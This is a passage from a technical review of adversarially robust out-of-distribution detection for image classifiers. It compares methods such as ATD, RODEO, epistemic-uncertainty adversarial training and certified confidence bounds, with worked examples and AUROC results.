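where each maximum is over the changes allowed by the budget. The first term is ordinary adversarial training. For an auxiliary outlier x′, the second term finds the change that pulls the prediction furthest from equal probabilities, and trains the network to give equal probabilities there.

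*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2022) found that such defences were much weaker than their developers had reported. Some developers had attacked the classifier instead of the detector. Others had limited perturbations to as little as 1/255 or had left the familiar images unaltered. Almost every earlier method did worse than random guessing on CIFAR-10 when PGD was used to attack the detection score and could perturb both familiar and unfamiliar images by up to 8/255.

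The paper's own method, ATD, trains a discriminator, a network that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. The discriminator works on features from an adversarially trained classifier, which are easier for a generator to imitate than whole images. The generator supplies artificial outlier features, and a set of food photographs supplies real outliers. ATD perturbs the familiar images and the real outliers during training. It leaves the generated features unperturbed because they change constantly as the generator learns, and perturbing them made training unstable.

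Azizmalayeri and colleagues also used a two-dimensional example to show that the two halves of the objective conflict. Perturbing the familiar points during training pushed the decision boundary away from them, while perturbing the outliers pushed it back toward the familiar points. Where the two groups are close together, protecting one leaves less room to protect the other.

### How an AUROC can fall to zero

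A detector has an AUROC of 0 when it gives every familiar input a higher outlier score than every unfamiliar one. Suppose two familiar images have outlier scores of 0.20 and 0.30, two unfamiliar images have scores of 0.70 and 0.80, and an attack can move any score by 0.35. If the attacker raises the familiar scores to 0.55 and 0.65 and lowers the unfamiliar ones to 0.35 and 0.45, both familiar images score higher than both unfamiliar ones, and the AUROC falls from 1 to 0. If the attacker alters only the unfamiliar images, their scores of 0.35 and 0.45 are still above 0.20 and 0.30, so the AUROC stays at 1.

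*RODEO* uses this two-sided attack, which explains the score of zero it reports under 1,000 steps of PGD without adversarial training. The test is severe because the attacker alters every input the system receives. An attacker who controls only a few inputs has to hide them among other people's unaltered ones, which is harder.

The earlier CIFAR-10 scores for *RODEO* also come from a narrower task than recognising images from outside CIFAR-10. In each of ten experiments, one CIFAR-10 class was familiar and the other nine were outliers. With adversarial training, the AUROC under attack ranged from 0.552 when cats were the familiar class to 0.814 when cars were, and averaged 0.702. Under AutoAttack, a different attack suite, the average was similar at 0.693, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on PGD failing to find effective attacks.

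When all ten CIFAR-10 classes were familiar, the results depended heavily on the outliers. *RODEO* compares several detectors on eight collections that mostly differ greatly from CIFAR-10, such as digits, scenes and flowers, and on CIFAR-100, which is much more similar. Its published averages include CIFAR-100 for only some detectors, so the averages below cover just the other eight collections for every detector. ATOM, another adversarially trained detector, selects the auxiliary outliers that it scores as most familiar.

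| Detector | AUROC, eight collections, clean | AUROC, eight collections, attacked | AUROC, CIFAR-100, clean | AUROC, CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, no defence | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| ATOM | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| ALOE | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| ATD | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| RODEO | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.38 |

ATD and RODEO are far more robust than the other methods on the eight collections, and do only slightly worse on clean images. On CIFAR-100, both do worse than chance under attack, and their scores on clean images are well below the undefended network's. Adversarial training has made detection more robust for outliers that look unlike CIFAR-10 images, such as flowers, but not for animals that resemble those in CIFAR-10.

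### Outliers close to the familiar data

*RODEO* attributes much of its robustness to the outliers it trains on, which it generates by editing familiar images. The method collects words related to the class name, such as "nail" for "screw", and descriptions of damage, such as "broken screw". It then adds noise to a familiar image and uses an image generator to remove the noise while steering the result towards one of these descriptions. A filter discards results that still look too much like the original class.

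A simplified calculation shows why nearby outliers should help. Suppose each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, the unfamiliar inputs met in use follow one centred on 4, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. An attacker can move any input by 1. A detector trained on outliers centred on 4 puts its boundary halfway, at 2, and misses 16% of the attacked unfamiliar inputs. If the training outliers are centred on 6 instead, the boundary moves to 3 and the detector misses half. Training on distant outliers makes the detector classify more of the range between the two groups as familiar, so an attacker can move an unfamiliar input into that range with only a small change.

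In the experiments, generated outliers improved detection much more for images that look nothing like ImageNet than for ordinary photographs. In the one-class task on CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave an AUROC under attack of 0.693 with plain ImageNet pictures as outliers and 0.702 with generated ones. Generated outliers raised the AUROC from 0.428 to 0.946 for handwritten digits, and from 0.013 to 0.686 for brain scans. But on a collection of industrial parts, some with defects, the AUROC reached only 0.149 even with generated outliers.

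### Perturbing familiar images to shape epistemic uncertainty

A defender with no auxiliary outliers can instead make uncertainty rise with distance from the familiar images. Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, did this for ensembles of five dropout networks. For each training image, they take one gradient step of random size ε in the direction that lowers the mutual information I. Alongside the usual loss on clean images, training then minimises

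[(I(x′) − I(x)) / ln K − ε/ε_max]²

where x′ is the altered image, K is the number of classes and ε_max is 0.02, or about five levels out of 255. At the largest step, the objective asks mutual information to rise by ln K, the highest value it can ever take. An attack that should have lowered the uncertainty is thus supposed to raise it in proportion to its size.

Everett and colleagues judge detectors only at false-positive rates below 1%, arguing that users won't accept more false alarms. They report the area under that part of the ROC curve, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A score of 0.75 means the detector catches about half of the unfamiliar images, on average over those rates. They make the attacked images by altering unfamiliar ones with a single gradient step to lower their mutual information.

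| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary ensemble, clean | New training, clean | Ordinary ensemble, attacked | New training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| MNIST | Random noise | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Product photographs | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

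The ordinary ensemble trained on digits did not reliably detect even random noise, a failure that might not have been visible in the full AUROC. The new training fixed this and improved detection on most of the small-image datasets, without using any auxiliary outliers. Detection improved only slightly on the larger ImageNet photographs. The paper claims that scores rise to at least 0.75, but this isn't true of every row in its results. Classification accuracy fell by 5% on CIFAR-10 and by 7% on ImageNet.

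The CIFAR-10 row also suggests that the attack was weak. House numbers altered to look familiar were easier to detect than unaltered ones, at 0.84 against 0.68. An attacker could have done better by not altering them, so 0.84 can't be the worst case. The networks had trained on the same one-step attack, and Everett and colleagues leave multi-step versions to later work.

Their objective raises uncertainty on slightly altered familiar images, which is what a detector of adversarial inputs needs. But they tested the method only on unfamiliar images, so it is unknown whether it would detect altered familiar ones.

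### Guaranteed limits on confidence

Because better attacks defeated so many of these defences, Bitterwolf and colleagues sought a mathematical guarantee. They compute an upper limit on the network's confidence under any permitted change to an outlier, and train the network to lower that limit.

The method, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value with the range of values an attacker could give it and passes these ranges through the network. Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ − 3x₂, where x₁ can lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output is at most 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9 and at least 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1. If the unit then sets negative values to zero, the next layer receives a range from 0 to 0.9. The ranges after the last layer give a limit on the probability of each class.

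For the chimpanzee, this guarantees that confidence stays below 22.7% under any change of up to 0.01 per pixel, where 10% would be complete uncertainty. For this network, Bitterwolf and colleagues enforced the limit on only the 80% of training outliers where it was easiest to achieve. The outlier collection still contained some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, and enforcing low confidence around those would have made the network uncertain about familiar images too.

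Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein reported almost no loss of accuracy with their earlier method. A year later, in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (2021), they called its 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 far from the state of the art. The ranges widen as they pass through more layers, so the method needs fairly shallow networks, and it doesn't scale to ImageNet.

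Their new method leaves the classifier alone and certifies a separate discriminator, which estimates the probability p(familiar | x) that an input is familiar. The final prediction for class y is

p(y | x) = p(y | x, familiar) p(familiar | x) + (1/K)(1 − p(familiar | x))

If the discriminator is sure that an input is unfamiliar, every class gets the same probability, whatever the classifier's output. Mixing in equal probabilities never changes which class comes first, so accuracy doesn't suffer. And because the classifier's own probability can't exceed 1, the confidence anywhere within the budget is at most

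(K − 1)/K × max p(familiar | x′) + 1/K

If there are ten classes and the discriminator's output never exceeds 0.2 within the budget, the confidence can't exceed 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28. This limit holds even if an attacker completely controls the classifier, so developers can make the classifier as deep as they like.

A low limit on the confidence assigned to outliers is useful only if familiar images have higher confidence, but a discriminator that gives strong guarantees also tends to give familiar images a low probability of being familiar. Meinke and colleagues add a constant to the discriminator's raw output, which improves the detection of unaltered outliers but weakens the guarantees. The limits also apply only to perturbations up to a chosen size. For CIFAR-10, Bitterwolf and colleagues chose 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255.

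Neither guarantee covers altered versions of familiar images. Meinke and colleagues exclude them because protecting them usually reduces accuracy on clean images. An attacker can therefore still lower the system's confidence in a familiar image and cause a false alarm. If the attacker alters a picture of a dog so that the classifier labels it a cat, the discriminator may correctly classify the picture as familiar. The limit on confidence is then close to 1, so the system can accept the wrong answer without violating its guarantee.
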